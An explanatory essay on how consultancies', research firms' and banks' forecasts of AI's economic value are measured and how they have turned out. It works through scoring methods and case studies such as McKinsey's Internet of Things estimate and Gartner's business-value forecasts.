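# How investment firms' and consultancies' forecasts of AI's economic value have turned out

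## Who forecasts AI's economic value and what the figures measure

Since about 2013, consultancies, technology research firms, banks and asset managers have published estimates of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be worth to companies or to the world economy, often in the trillions of dollars. Most people know a report only by its headline figure. Many of the target dates have now passed, so it is possible to judge how good the estimates were. Doing so requires knowing what each one measured, which varies much more than the shared terms "value" and "impact" suggest.

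One of the most widely repeated figures comes from *Sizing the prize*, released in June 2017 by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which estimated that AI could contribute up to $15.7 trillion to the global economy in 2030. This is the gain for that year alone, in 2016 dollars at market exchange rates. PwC assigned $6.6 trillion of it to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumption, meaning that people buy more because products are better and cheaper. The gain is measured against a baseline, the path PwC assumed the economy would follow without AI. The technical companion, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), put that baseline at $114 trillion in 2030, which AI could raise by up to 14%.

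The words "could" and "up to" also matter, but writers tend to drop them. Chainey (2017), in *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*, wrote on the World Economic Forum's website that global GDP "will be" 14% higher. PwC's own technical report also uses "will be" in a table comparing its study with rival studies. Strictly, a forecast states what someone expects to happen by a date. Many of the best-known figures are potential estimates, which give what the world could gain if firms used a technology to a stated extent, but not the probability that firms will. Below, "forecast" covers both unless the difference matters.

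### The forecasters and what they sell

Consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC sell advice to managers, including advice on adopting AI. PwC said openly that it was using its findings to help clients stand out from their competitors.

Technology research firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester sell market data and analysis to companies that buy technology and vendors that supply it. They usually publish the headline figure in a free press release and give the full forecast to paying clients. In IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Will Contribute $19.9 Trillion to the Global Economy through 2030* (2024), a research manager recommended this kind of analysis to any vendor that wants to understand the impact of its own products.

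Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are sell-side firms, meaning banks and brokers that sell securities and publish research about them. They also seek business from the companies they write about, as Briggs (2023) disclosed for Goldman on the opening slide of *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*.

ARK Invest, founded by Cathie Wood, invests clients' money for a fee and publishes a yearly report, *Big Ideas*, on the technologies it expects to pay off. In *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, a talk on the 2026 edition, the firm's chief futurist, Brett Winton, called AI "the central dynamo" of a new era of growth.

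Firms choose what to measure partly based on what they sell. A vendor planning next year's sales wants to know how much customers will spend, while a shareholder cares about profits and share prices. Headlines can present any of these figures as the value of AI.

### One purchase, five values

Larkfield, an invented company, fills in tax returns for households. It buys an AI tool for $1 million a year, which lets it do the same work with $5 million less of staff time. Larkfield keeps its prices the same, but customers now get their returns in a day instead of two weeks, and together they would have paid $3 million more for that speed. Some of the staff who leave, whose wages totaled $2 million, find jobs in which they produce as much as before. The rest retire or stay out of work. Investors value the tool's vendor at ten times its yearly revenue.

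| Quantity | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue | $1 million a year | The fee for the tool |
| Buyer's saving | $4 million a year | $5 million less in wages, minus the fee |
| Consumer surplus | $3 million a year | What the faster service is worth to customers beyond the price they pay |
| Addition to GDP | $2 million a year | What the former staff produce in their new jobs |
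| Vendor's market value | $10 million, once | Ten times the new revenue |

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Larkfield's customers pay what they paid before, so the company's sales add nothing new to GDP. The fee moves $1 million from Larkfield to the vendor, which we assume can serve one more customer at almost no cost, and $4 million that used to be wages becomes Larkfield's profit. GDP rises only if the former staff produce something else. It would have risen by $5 million if all of them had found equally productive work and not at all if none had, though Larkfield would have saved the same amount either way. GDP excludes the customers' $3 million benefit because statisticians record the prices people paid, not the prices they would have been willing to pay. Statisticians do adjust for some improvements in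 quality, but they could easily miss this one.

The figures in the column also cannot be added together. The $10 million is what investors pay today for the vendor's future profits, so adding it to the yearly fee counts the same money twice.

Actual headline figures vary just as widely. Gartner (2018) forecast that AI would produce $3.9 trillion of "business value" in 2022, while Gartner (2021) forecast AI software revenue of $62.5 billion for the same year. The first figure is more than sixty times the second, but the two are compatible because Gartner uses "business value" to mean what firms gain from using AI, through lower costs, new revenue and better customer experience. Gartner defined customer experience by its effect on the company's indirect costs, so it is not a measure of consumer surplus. A single Goldman Sachs article on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and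 code, has a similar gap between a possible gain of almost $7 trillion in world GDP and a $150 billion market for generative AI software.

Converting a yearly benefit into market value makes the figure much larger. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025) estimated that full adoption could bring the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, a net benefit of $920 billion a year. It then converted this into $13 trillion to $16 trillion of extra market value, or 14 to 17 times the yearly sum. As Fortune (2025) noted, the result depends on valuation multiples, which are how many dollars investors will pay for a dollar of yearly earnings. The shares here are mostly those of AI's buyers, whereas in the Larkfield example they were the vendor's. ARK's 2023 forecast was larger, at $200 trillion of market value by 2030 for companies behind a range of new technologies,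 including AI. Fortune (2023) compared that with a world economy of about $100 trillion. The comparison conveys the scale, but it sets the price of owning companies against one year's production, and the first can reasonably exceed the second.

Forecasters leave out consumer surplus more often than any other quantity. McKinsey is a partial exception, because its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, expected much of the value of the twelve technologies it studied in 2013 to go to consumers. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) tabulated fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth and marked consumer surplus "not discussed" for thirteen.

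Some totals mix several of these quantities. IDC's $19.9 trillion includes the revenue of AI vendors, the revenue of their suppliers and the gains of the firms that adopt AI. It also includes what IDC calls induced effects: the spending of households whose income rises along the way. Axios' *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (2024) pointed out that even the construction of data centres is in there. Adding up revenues along a supply chain can count a dollar more than once, since the price of a chip is part of the price of the computing service that runs on it. The total is also cumulative, covering all the years through 2030. For 2030 alone, IDC gave 3.5% of world GDP, which on PwC's baseline would be about $4 trillion. So a reader who compares the two headlines will think IDC the more optimistic, when its figure for 2030 is roughly a quarter of PwC's. (IDC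 has since raised its numbers to $22.3 trillion and 3.7%.)

Forecasts also cover AI capital spending, the money that goes into data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. Morgan Stanley expects about $800 billion of it in 2026, according to E*TRADE, the bank's online broker. This spending is a cost to whoever builds the data centres and doesn't measure what they will earn.

Journalists often misreport what a forecast measures. McKinsey's 2023 estimate for generative AI, $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, adds up the gains from 63 ways companies could use it. The National (2023) reported the sum as "global corporate profits". Yee, Chui and colleagues (2023), writing with the World Economic Forum, described it as an addition to the global economy by 2040. In *AI’s Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts*, O'Sullivan (2023) described McKinsey's larger total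 for all AI, $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, as money that the AI market "could soon rake in". Revenue on that scale would equal between a sixth and a quarter of world output in 2022.

### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Forecasts for whole economies come in GDP or in one of two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise while GDP stands still: Larkfield's output per hour jumps as soon as the staff leave, whatever becomes of them. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The two are related by a standard formula:

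growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + α × growth in capital per hour

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, about one third. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms install more equipment. If they continue until capital has grown as fast as output, labour productivity grows 1 ÷ (1 − α), or about 1.5, times as fast as TFP. The same study can therefore give two figures. Cunningham reports that OECD economists estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Comparing one forecaster's TFP figure with another's labour productivity figure can make their forecasts seem to differ by about 50% when they agree.

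Confusing levels with growth rates is a more serious mistake. PwC's "14% higher in 2030" describes a level, meaning how far the economy stands above its baseline in that year. McKinsey's main estimate in 2018, "1.2% a year", describes extra growth. Over twelve years, 1.2% a year compounds to about 15%, so the two claims are nearly the same size even though the figures look an order of magnitude apart. PwC's forecast can also be expressed as a growth rate. World GDP was about $75 trillion in 2016, and reaching the baseline of $114 trillion by 2030 takes growth of 3.0% a year. Reaching that baseline plus the $15.7 trillion PwC attributes to AI takes 4.0%.

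A higher level of output does not necessarily mean permanently faster growth. PwC explicitly did not claim that AI would change the world's long-run growth rate. The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, whose 2023 essay Cunningham summarises, treated the effects on output level and growth rate separately. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and their work is 60% of the economy, it raises output by 18% (0.3 × 0.6) over ten years and then adds nothing further. In another scenario, AI also speeds up innovation, which adds one percentage point to annual growth. Output then nearly doubles after twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline.

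Even forecasters can go slightly wrong when they restate a level of GDP as a growth rate. PwC's *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025) equates a gain of up to 15 points by 2035 with one extra point of growth a year. But an economy needs about 1.4 extra points of growth a year to end up 15% above its baseline after ten years. PwC's two figures fit better if it measured the 15 points against the economy's present size, so that the economy grows by, say, 45% over the decade instead of 30%.

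Growth-rate forecasts can also be misread. ARK's 2026 figure of 7.3% a year by 2030, which Krasnova reported, is for total world growth, not AI's contribution to it. In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points over the ten years "following widespread adoption", but they did not say when those years would begin. In a later forecast with calendar dates, Goldman Sachs put the boost to US GDP growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

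### How the genre grew

Before 2016, AI was usually one entry in a longer list. The McKinsey Global Institute's report of May 2013 picked a dozen "disruptive" technologies from about a hundred candidates and estimated their combined worth at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year by 2025. Lists of promising technologies were already common. McKinsey's was new because it also measured their economic impact, according to Business Standard's *The $33-trn tech payoff* (2013), a reprint of a New York Times article. The report covered what would now be called AI mainly under "the automation of knowledge work".

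Between 2016 and 2019, firms began publishing reports specifically on AI, and their forecasts grew larger. The consultancy Accenture projected that AI would raise US growth in 2035 from 2.6% to 4.6% a year. McKinsey expected automation to add 0.8 to 1.4% a year over fifty years, and the PwC and Gartner figures followed in 2017 and 2018. A 2016 study by the firm Analysis Group, funded by Facebook and included in PwC's survey of earlier work, gave a lower estimate of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion in total over ten years.

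The current wave of forecasts began in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Goldman's economists assessed which tasks in more than 900 US occupations generative AI could do. McKinsey published its estimate that June, followed by IDC in 2024 and Morgan Stanley in 2025. The forecasts do not all cover the same kinds of AI. Goldman's main case excluded jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour, whereas $430 billion of Morgan Stanley's $920 billion estimate comes from humanoid robots and other embodied AI.

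Other institutions build on these numbers. *Surveying forecasts of AI's economic effects*, which the Swiss asset manager Pictet wrote for investors, compares forecasts from Goldman, McKinsey and PwC with academic estimates and concludes that the higher figures are more likely to be right. Its table lists McKinsey's forecast as productivity gains of 0.5% to 3.4% a year, while Cunningham, working from the same McKinsey report, lists 0.1% to 0.6%. McKinsey's lower range covers generative AI alone, and its higher range also includes every other kind of automation.

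In 2024 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a model of AI's effects on output and inflation. The bank assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade and found that GDP would end up almost 30% higher. According to Cunningham, the 1.5-point figure is based on the essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek and on Goldman's March 2023 report.

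## Turning a headline figure into a claim that can be checked

Details tend to get lost when one institution repeats another's figure. Recovering them takes six steps. The order matters because anyone who looks up the outcome first may unintentionally choose the reading of the forecast that fits it.

1. Find the original document. Journalists drop conditions, and even publishers give inconsistent accounts of their own work. The Internet of Things (IoT) means sensors and machines that networks link to computers. Manyika and Chui (2015), in *By 2025, Internet of things applications could have $11 trillion impact*, summarised their research on it for the McKinsey Global Institute and wrote that 40% of its potential value required different systems to work together. Six years later Chui, Collins and Patel (2021), in *The Internet of Things*, gave the 2015 finding as about 62%.

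2. Copy out the exact quantity, region, target date, price year and conditions. "By 2025" can mean during 2025 or in all the years up to it. McKinsey's IoT figure was for one year, but McKendrick (2015), in *McKinsey Report Sizes IoT Market in the Trillions*, wrote that IoT "will add" $4 trillion to $11 trillion to the world economy by 2025, which sounds like a running total. The price year matters because US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so PwC's $15.7 trillion, in 2016 dollars, is roughly $21 trillion in 2025 dollars.

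3. Decide whether the figure is a forecast, a scenario or a potential estimate. A scenario is what would follow from a set of assumptions, with no claim about how likely they are. "Will" and "we expect" usually signal a forecast, while "could" and "up to" signal a potential estimate. It is worth checking how the authors calculated the figure too, since the label and the calculation can disagree.

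4. Name the baseline. Suppose a bank forecasts that AI will put GDP 5% above a baseline of 100, and GDP comes in at 98. AI may have added nothing. It may also have added 5 to an economy that a recession would otherwise have cut to 93. Nobody ever observes the baseline, so a claim of this kind needs a separate estimate of what AI contributed.

5. Name the data that would settle the claim. Company accounts show vendors' revenue and national accounts show output, but no official series covers consumer surplus. If the right data don't exist, it is better to write that down now than to substitute whatever data are handy.

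6. Fix the scoring rule before looking at the outcome. The team behind the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count half. Both rules are reasonable, so a forecaster who chose between them afterwards could choose the better score. (The team publishes both.)

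### Scoring rules and how they mislead

Suppose that in 2015 a research firm forecast that yearly sales of some type of software would double from $100 billion to $200 billion by 2020 because more companies would buy it. The firm gave a range of $150 billion to $300 billion for 2020. Sales were $160 billion that year and reached $200 billion in 2022.

The error ratio is the forecast divided by the outcome. When a forecast is about change, the ratio should compare changes. Here, comparing total sales gives 200 ÷ 160, or 1.25, but both totals include $100 billion of sales that already existed, which makes the error look smaller. The firm predicted $100 billion of growth and sales grew by $60 billion, a ratio of 1.67. Averaging error ratios can also mislead. If one forecast is twice the outcome (a ratio of 2) and another is half the outcome (0.5), their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly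 suggests a bias towards optimism. The geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, avoids this.

The firm also passes a range test, since $160 billion lies between $150 billion and $300 billion, but it would have passed even if the actual figure had been $290 billion. A rival that forecast $170 billion to $190 billion would fail, though its forecast was closer and more useful for planning a budget. A score should therefore include the width of the range alongside the hit or miss, as well as the probability if the forecaster stated one. Someone who publishes 90% ranges should miss one time in ten, but without a stated probability nobody can tell how many misses are too many.

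Measured in time, the firm's forecast came true two years late. This is often the fairest way to treat a technology that spreads as predicted, but more slowly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compared events with the group's own published scenario and found quantitative measures moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario puts one year away takes about 18 months. But an error in years depends heavily on how fast the quantity grows. If it grows 2% a year and is 10% below the forecast, it will reach the forecast level more than five years late. If it grows 40% a year, it can be half the forecast and only about two years behind. Nobody can calculate the delay until the quantity reaches the predicted level, which it may never do.

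Finally, one can check whether the mechanism the forecaster described produced the result. If the number of software buyers stayed flat and vendors raised prices by 60%, the research firm came close for the wrong reason, and its next forecast deserves less trust than the ratio alone would justify. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes a real case. Electricity prices were close to the agency's projections, but partly because cheap natural gas and cheaper renewable power offset the higher capital and compliance costs it had anticipated. The weakness of this test is that it requires judgement and often relies on the forecaster's own explanation, whereas anyone can calculate the ratio and the range in minutes.

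### Whether a potential estimate can be wrong

A consultancy could object that none of this applies to an estimate of potential value, which is conditional on firms using the technology as much as the consultancy assumed. If they use it less, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, just as a doctor who tells a patient that a diet could take off ten kilos hasn't made a mistake if the patient never starts it.

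Firms often qualify their figures. In their 2021 review of the IoT estimate, Chui and colleagues warned that their figures were not adjusted for risk or probability and did not represent contributions to GDP or sales of IoT products. McKinsey's 2013 report on disruptive technologies and PwC's *Sizing the prize* also carry disclaimers. One objection to comparing such figures with what happened is therefore that it holds the firms to a prediction they expressly declined to make.

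The objection is right for an estimate of pure potential. Morgan Stanley's figure of $920 billion a year assumes full adoption, so the fair test is whether companies that have fully adopted AI gain as much as the bank calculated, regardless of how many companies have done so.

But many of these estimates come with a date, which makes them forecasts for that date. If the doctor says "up to ten kilos by June", the patient will reasonably take this as a forecast for June. If no outcome in 2025 could count against a figure for 2025, the figure contains no information about that year and nobody should use it in a business plan.

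People do use such figures as forecasts. Fortune's headline for Manyika and Chui's article gave only the top of the range, $11 trillion. In the text they gave the full range and described three obstacles that companies would have to overcome, but they left out the warning about probability. McKendrick changed "could" to "will". The GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators, called the estimate "the most optimistic IoT forecast yet from a major research institute". Axios wrote in *Internet of Things projected to generate up to $12.6 trillion by 2030* that McKinsey had "projected" the 2015 range. McKinsey had long since lowered the range by 2025, but the trade site Consultancy.uk found in *Five predictions for 2025, revisited* (2025) that several reports published that year still cited the original as current.

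McKinsey treated it as a forecast too. The firm wrote in *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030* (2021), its web summary of the review, that the market had grown "not as fast as we expected in 2015".

The EIA's long-range energy projections are also a precedent for scoring figures that their publisher refuses to call predictions. The EIA describes them as "not statements of what will happen", but says in its 2026 outlook that governments, companies and planners rely on them. It therefore publishes comparisons with what did happen, using 2012 dollars throughout to remove the effect of inflation. It also separates errors that come from how the projections are designed from mistakes about the world. The main projections assume that current laws stay as they are, so they were too low on wind and solar power partly because Congress kept extending tax credits. The agency's mistake about the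 world was failing to anticipate how productive shale gas drilling would become.

It would still be unfair to blame authors for everything other people do with their numbers. The best solution is to report two verdicts, one on what the text says and one on how people used the figure. Suppose a consultancy writes that AI could save banks $50 billion a year by 2025 if every bank adopts it, and newspapers announce that AI will save banks $50 billion. Banks with half the industry's business adopt it and save $15 billion. If the others would have gained as much, full adoption would have saved $30 billion, so the text was too high by a ratio of 1.67. The newspapers' version was too high by 3.33. The rest of the gap, a factor of two, is adoption that the consultancy never promised. (The banks that adopt first probably have the most to gain, so $30 billion may be generous.)

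### McKinsey's estimate for the Internet of Things

McKinsey's IoT estimate is a good example to work through because the firm later went back and checked it. McKinsey also reached it by adding up the gains from many separate uses, the same method it later used for generative AI.

In the original 2015 report, *The Internet of Things: Mapping the value beyond the hype*, the McKinsey Global Institute claimed that IoT could have a worldwide economic impact of $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion per year in 2025, from more than 150 applications. The total includes some consumer surplus, so GDP statistics alone could not confirm it. The institute excluded smartphones and personal computers, which are mainly designed to take input from people.

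McKinsey called the figure potential value, but the way it was calculated makes it closer to a forecast. For each application, the analysts multiply adoption (the share of potential users who have put the system into full use by a given year), impact (how much it improves costs or revenue) and scale (the size of what it can affect). If a million factories could use a sensor system, 20% of them have it by 2025 and each saves $50,000 a year, that application is valued at $10 billion a year. Experts in each field supply the adoption rates. The 2015 range therefore included an estimate of how many users would have IoT systems by 2025, and it is fair to ask whether that estimate was right.

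For each application, McKinsey's baseline was the cost or revenue that a system could change, such as the daily cost of a hospital bed. Consultancy.uk noted at the end of 2025 that there was no officially accepted measure of what IoT contributes to the world economy. The claim can therefore be checked only against McKinsey's own review, in which Chui and colleagues re-estimated the value for both 2020 and 2025.

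| | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2020, as estimated in 2015 | $1.1 trillion | $2.35 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Value in 2020, as estimated in 2021 | $0.74 trillion | $1.17 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Cut | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| Value in 2025, as estimated in 2015 | $3.9 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $11.1 trillion |
| Value in 2025, as estimated in 2021 | $2.8 trillion | $4.55 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
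| Cut | 28% | 39% | 43% |

McKinsey did not publish midpoints, so the ones here are simple averages. The cuts are calculated from rounded figures (McKinsey gives 44% for the high end in 2025). US consumer prices rose about 9% between 2015 and 2020, so if the later estimates are in later dollars, the real cuts are slightly deeper.

Chui and colleagues wrote that users had captured $1.6 trillion in 2020, in the lower end of the 2015 range. By that figure, the 2015 estimate passes the range test, and its midpoint has an error ratio of about 1.5. But in their charts, $1.6 trillion is the top of the 2020 range and is labelled potential value, and in one passage they put the value generated at $1.3 trillion. If the true figure was near the bottom of the 2020 range, $0.74 trillion, it fell below the 2015 range. All of these numbers rest on expert judgement, so even the 2020 outcome is an estimate.

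The same caution applies with more force to the estimates for 2025. McKinsey revised its range in 2021, four years before the date it was forecasting, and used the same method as the first time. The new high end is below the midpoint of the old range, which shows how far the firm changed its mind but not what happened in 2025.

The revision can also be expressed as a delay. For 2030, Chui and colleagues estimated $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion. If value grows steadily between their 2025 and 2030 figures, the high scenario would reach the old $11.1 trillion in early 2029, about four years late. The low scenario would reach the old $3.9 trillion about two and a half years late.

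Chui and colleagues attributed 75% of the cut to the high-end estimate for 2025 to slower adoption and 25% to smaller gains per application. Changes in scale made little difference. Factories account for about two fifths of the cut, and 70% of manufacturers had not moved beyond pilot projects. Self-driving vehicles had also proved harder to build and license than expected. Homes were the only setting whose estimates rose for both years, partly because adoption of robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices in developed countries rose from 3% to 10%.

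Chui told Axios that most of the difficulty in factories lay in changing the organisation rather than in the technology. He may well be right, but McKinsey's IoT practice sells help with such changes and had served more than 350 large clients. Or many pilots may have earned too little to justify extending them, since the review lists the cost of the technology and its installation among the obstacles. In 2015 Manyika and Chui had correctly named incompatible systems, security and organisational change as the main barriers, but they overestimated how quickly companies would overcome them.

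A few figures are available for 2025, but none measures value to users. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, put the enterprise IoT market at $324 billion that year and the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion. Manyika and Chui had expected more than two thirds of the value to come from business uses, which is at least $2.6 trillion at the low end of their estimate. Spending figures can't show whether the estimate was right, because that depends on how much benefit companies got from each dollar they spent. If they got $10, they gained $3.2 trillion and the estimate holds up, but if they got $3, they gained about $1 trillion and the estimate was far too high.

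Forecasts of countable things are much easier to score. In 2018 the GSMA forecast more than 25 billion IoT connections by 2025, and IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion. If the two organisations count similar things, the error ratio is about 1.2, and the forecast is a little over a year early at current growth rates. The GSMA also forecast $1.1 trillion of IoT revenue. That is 3.4 times the $324 billion figure, but the two aren't comparable because the smaller one leaves out consumers.

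Economists have tried to measure the contribution to growth directly. GSMA Intelligence asked companies in 14 countries how much IoT had saved them and concluded, in *The contribution of IoT to economic growth* (2019), that it was raising productivity by as much as 0.2% of GDP. Applied to the whole world, that is less than $200 billion a year, compared with McKinsey's $1.6 trillion for 2020. Part of the gap is because McKinsey also counts benefits to consumers. Aquije Ballon, Bahia and Castells, in *From Physical to Digital*, found that IoT connections made a significant contribution to GDP growth across 163 countries, but their data end in 2022.

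Edquist, Goodridge and Haskel (2021), in *The Internet of Things and economic growth in a panel of countries*, were much more optimistic. They extrapolated from an earlier wave of computing and estimated IoT's potential contribution at 0.99% of world GDP a year from 2018 to 2030, or about $849 billion. If those gains accumulate, they reach about $6 trillion a year by 2025, well inside McKinsey's original range. But this is also an estimate of potential, so its agreement with McKinsey's is weak evidence about what happened.

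The best available guess for 2025 may be a crude extrapolation. The number of devices and enterprise spending both grew 13% in 2025. If the value captured had grown 13% a year from McKinsey's $1.6 trillion in 2020, it would have reached about $2.9 trillion in 2025. That is just inside the revised range and about a quarter below the original range of $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion. Reaching the bottom of the original range would have taken growth of about 20% a year, and reaching the top would have taken 47%. The $2.9 trillion would be too low if value per device has risen, but it starts from McKinsey's highest estimate for 2020.

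The verdict on the forecast as written is "not settled, probably too high". The figure as people used it, $11 trillion by 2025, was almost certainly too high. It was about 1.8 times the actual value if the top of McKinsey's revised range is right, and nearly 4 times if the extrapolation is right.

McKinsey deserves credit for making this possible. Along with a new number for 2030, Chui and colleagues printed the 2015 and 2021 estimates side by side for each of nine settings, including those where the firm had been most wrong, and estimated how much of the change came from adoption. The press was more interested in the new number. Axios put the $12.6 trillion in its headline and mentioned the cut further down.

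## Scoring forecasts of AI's value to business

In a 2013 report on disruptive technologies, McKinsey estimated that AI could be worth $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025 to the companies and people using it. The firm listed this estimate under "the automation of knowledge work", which means using software for tasks that take judgement, such as answering customers or reviewing contracts.

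### Multiplying wages by a productivity gain

McKinsey built up the total by taking groups of workers one at a time. For office workers it started with 125 million people who together cost their employers $4.4 trillion a year, or about $35,000 each. It assumed that AI tools could make them 40% to 50% more productive:

$4.4 trillion × 0.4 = $1.8 trillion a year

$4.4 trillion × 0.5 = $2.2 trillion a year

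This line supplies about a third of the estimate. The method is convenient because wage data are easy to find and the analyst has to guess only one other number. The result depends almost entirely on that guess and what it means.

Someone who becomes 50% more productive finishes the old workload in two thirds of the time, so an employer who wants no extra output saves a third of the wages, not half. Counting only these savings lowers the office workers' line to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. McKinsey's higher numbers hold only if employers want the additional work and value it as much as the work they already pay for. The calculation also leaves out the price of the AI and the hours people spend checking its output. It applies the gain to all 125 million workers, so if employers of half of them never buy the tools, the other half would have to become 80% to 100% more productive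 to reach the same total.

In a note to the exhibit, McKinsey said that it had not adjusted the figures for probability and that readers could not relate them to GDP or company revenue. The note therefore implies an estimate of potential value. But in an article about the same research, the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that the combined impact of all twelve technologies "will reach" $14 trillion to $33 trillion by 2025. Omohundro (2015), an AI researcher, took the five technologies he counted as AI and robotics and turned their annual ranges into a single sum, $50 trillion of value "to be created" through 2025. Like the estimate for the Internet of Things, this one should therefore be judged both on whether AI saved this much by 2025 and on whether it could have.

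### What AI had saved by 2025

National accounts don't record what AI saves, so surveys of companies provide much of the evidence. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reviewed several of these surveys. In one that the consultancy Deloitte published in January 2026, 40% of respondents reported cost savings and 20% reported improved revenue. Deloitte didn't say how large the gains were. In this survey and the others, most respondents reported no value yet.

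The 40% is enough for a rough test. If the companies with savings employ 40% of the office workers in McKinsey's calculation, then to reach even $1.8 trillion between them, they would have had to save the entire cost of their office staff or double what those people produce. If they employ two thirds of the office workers, they would still have had to save 60% of the cost, a change too large to go unnoticed.

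Surveys do miss some gains. Workers may keep the time they save for themselves. Competition may also force companies to pass savings on to customers, which is why McKinsey Quarterly argues that productivity improvements are unlikely to increase profits. That is a good reason to distrust measures based on profits, including the finding from McKinsey's 2026 company survey that only 37% of companies had seen AI affect their profits, reported by Estrada (2026) in *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets*. It is a weaker reason to doubt Deloitte's figure, because a company that passes on a saving has still made it.

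The 2013 range was far too high as a forecast of what AI would save by 2025. The surveys don't measure the size of the error, but a rough guess is possible. Suppose AI had cut the cost of all office work by 5%, which seems generous when most companies report no value from it. It would then have saved $220 billion, and McKinsey's estimate for office workers would be too high by a factor of eight to ten.

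McKinsey was more accurate about the mechanism. It expected machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, to take over parts of knowledge work. Its examples were Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Both answer questions in ordinary language, as today's chatbots do, but neither became the standard tool for office work. Language models came closer, but they reached the general public only with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Companies then had about three years to adopt them before McKinsey's target date, although the firm had allowed twelve years for the technology to develop and spread.

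AI does not yet save as much as McKinsey forecast in 2013, so it is unknown how late the forecast will turn out to be. McKinsey's more recent work suggests a delay of about five years. In November 2025 the McKinsey Global Institute described a midpoint scenario in which AI agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030. The US accounts for 38% of the world total in a model McKinsey published in 2026, which would make the scenario worth about $7.6 trillion worldwide. That is just above the bottom of the 2013 range, which is roughly $7.2 trillion in 2025 dollars, assuming McKinsey used 2013 prices. But the newer figure is also conditional and includes robots, so it is better evidence of what McKinsey now thinks than of what will happen.

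### Gartner's business value forecasts

Gartner's forecast had an earlier target date and firmer wording. In April 2018, it published the following figures for the business value companies worldwide would get from AI.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business value, $ billion | 692 | 1,175 | 1,901 | 2,649 | 3,346 | 3,923 |
| Growth on the year before | | 70% | 62% | 39% | 26% | 17% |

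Gartner expected an S-shaped curve, with fast growth at first and low growth after 2020. If growth had kept slowing at the same pace beyond 2022, business value would have levelled off at about $5.5 trillion. Instead, a new wave of adoption began around the end of 2022, the last year in the table. That is evidence against the shape of the curve but has little bearing on the 2022 figure, since ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year.

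Even the figures for the early years look high. Gartner attributed 46% of the 2018 total, about $540 billion, to virtual agents, a category that includes call-centre chatbots and automated financial advisers. That would pay the wages of 15 million office workers at McKinsey's average of $35,000. Some of the value was supposed to come from extra sales, but by Gartner's own description these agents took over simple requests and passed the harder ones to people. (The shares it gave for the four types of AI in 2018 add up to 102%.)

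In August 2019, Gartner (2019) also forecast that "AI augmentation" would be worth $2.9 trillion to businesses in 2021 and would add 6.2 billion hours of worker productivity. Augmentation means AI that helps people decide and learn, rather than AI that acts without them. Checking how well this forecast fits Gartner's other numbers requires no outcome data.

Gartner's 2018 forecast gave augmentation 36% of AI's business value in 2018, rising to 44% in 2022. Even at 44%, augmentation would have been worth about $1.5 trillion of the $3.3 trillion total for 2021, half the $2.9 trillion Gartner forecast a year later. The 2019 press release widens the mismatch by dating the 44% share to 2030. Unless augmentation's share was expected to peak before 2030 and then fall, $2.9 trillion in 2021 implies a total of at least $6.6 trillion for all AI, twice the figure in the table. Gartner may have revised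 its model or widened its definition of augmentation, or the two numbers may come from separate pieces of research. We can't tell from the arithmetic which explanation is right or which number was closer to the truth, but the numbers are too inconsistent to be quoted together as parts of one forecast.

Gartner forecast $2.9 trillion of value and 6.2 billion hours saved, but it did not say that the hours produced the money. For saved time to account for all of the value, each hour would have to be worth about $470, far more than almost any employer pays. At $50 an hour, the hours are worth $310 billion, or 11% of the total. The rest must be new revenue, better customer experience or savings on things other than labour, which are harder to measure than hours. The hours are a modest forecast, equal to about 3 million full-time jobs, whereas McKinsey's figure for office workers amounts to the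 output of at least 50 million workers.

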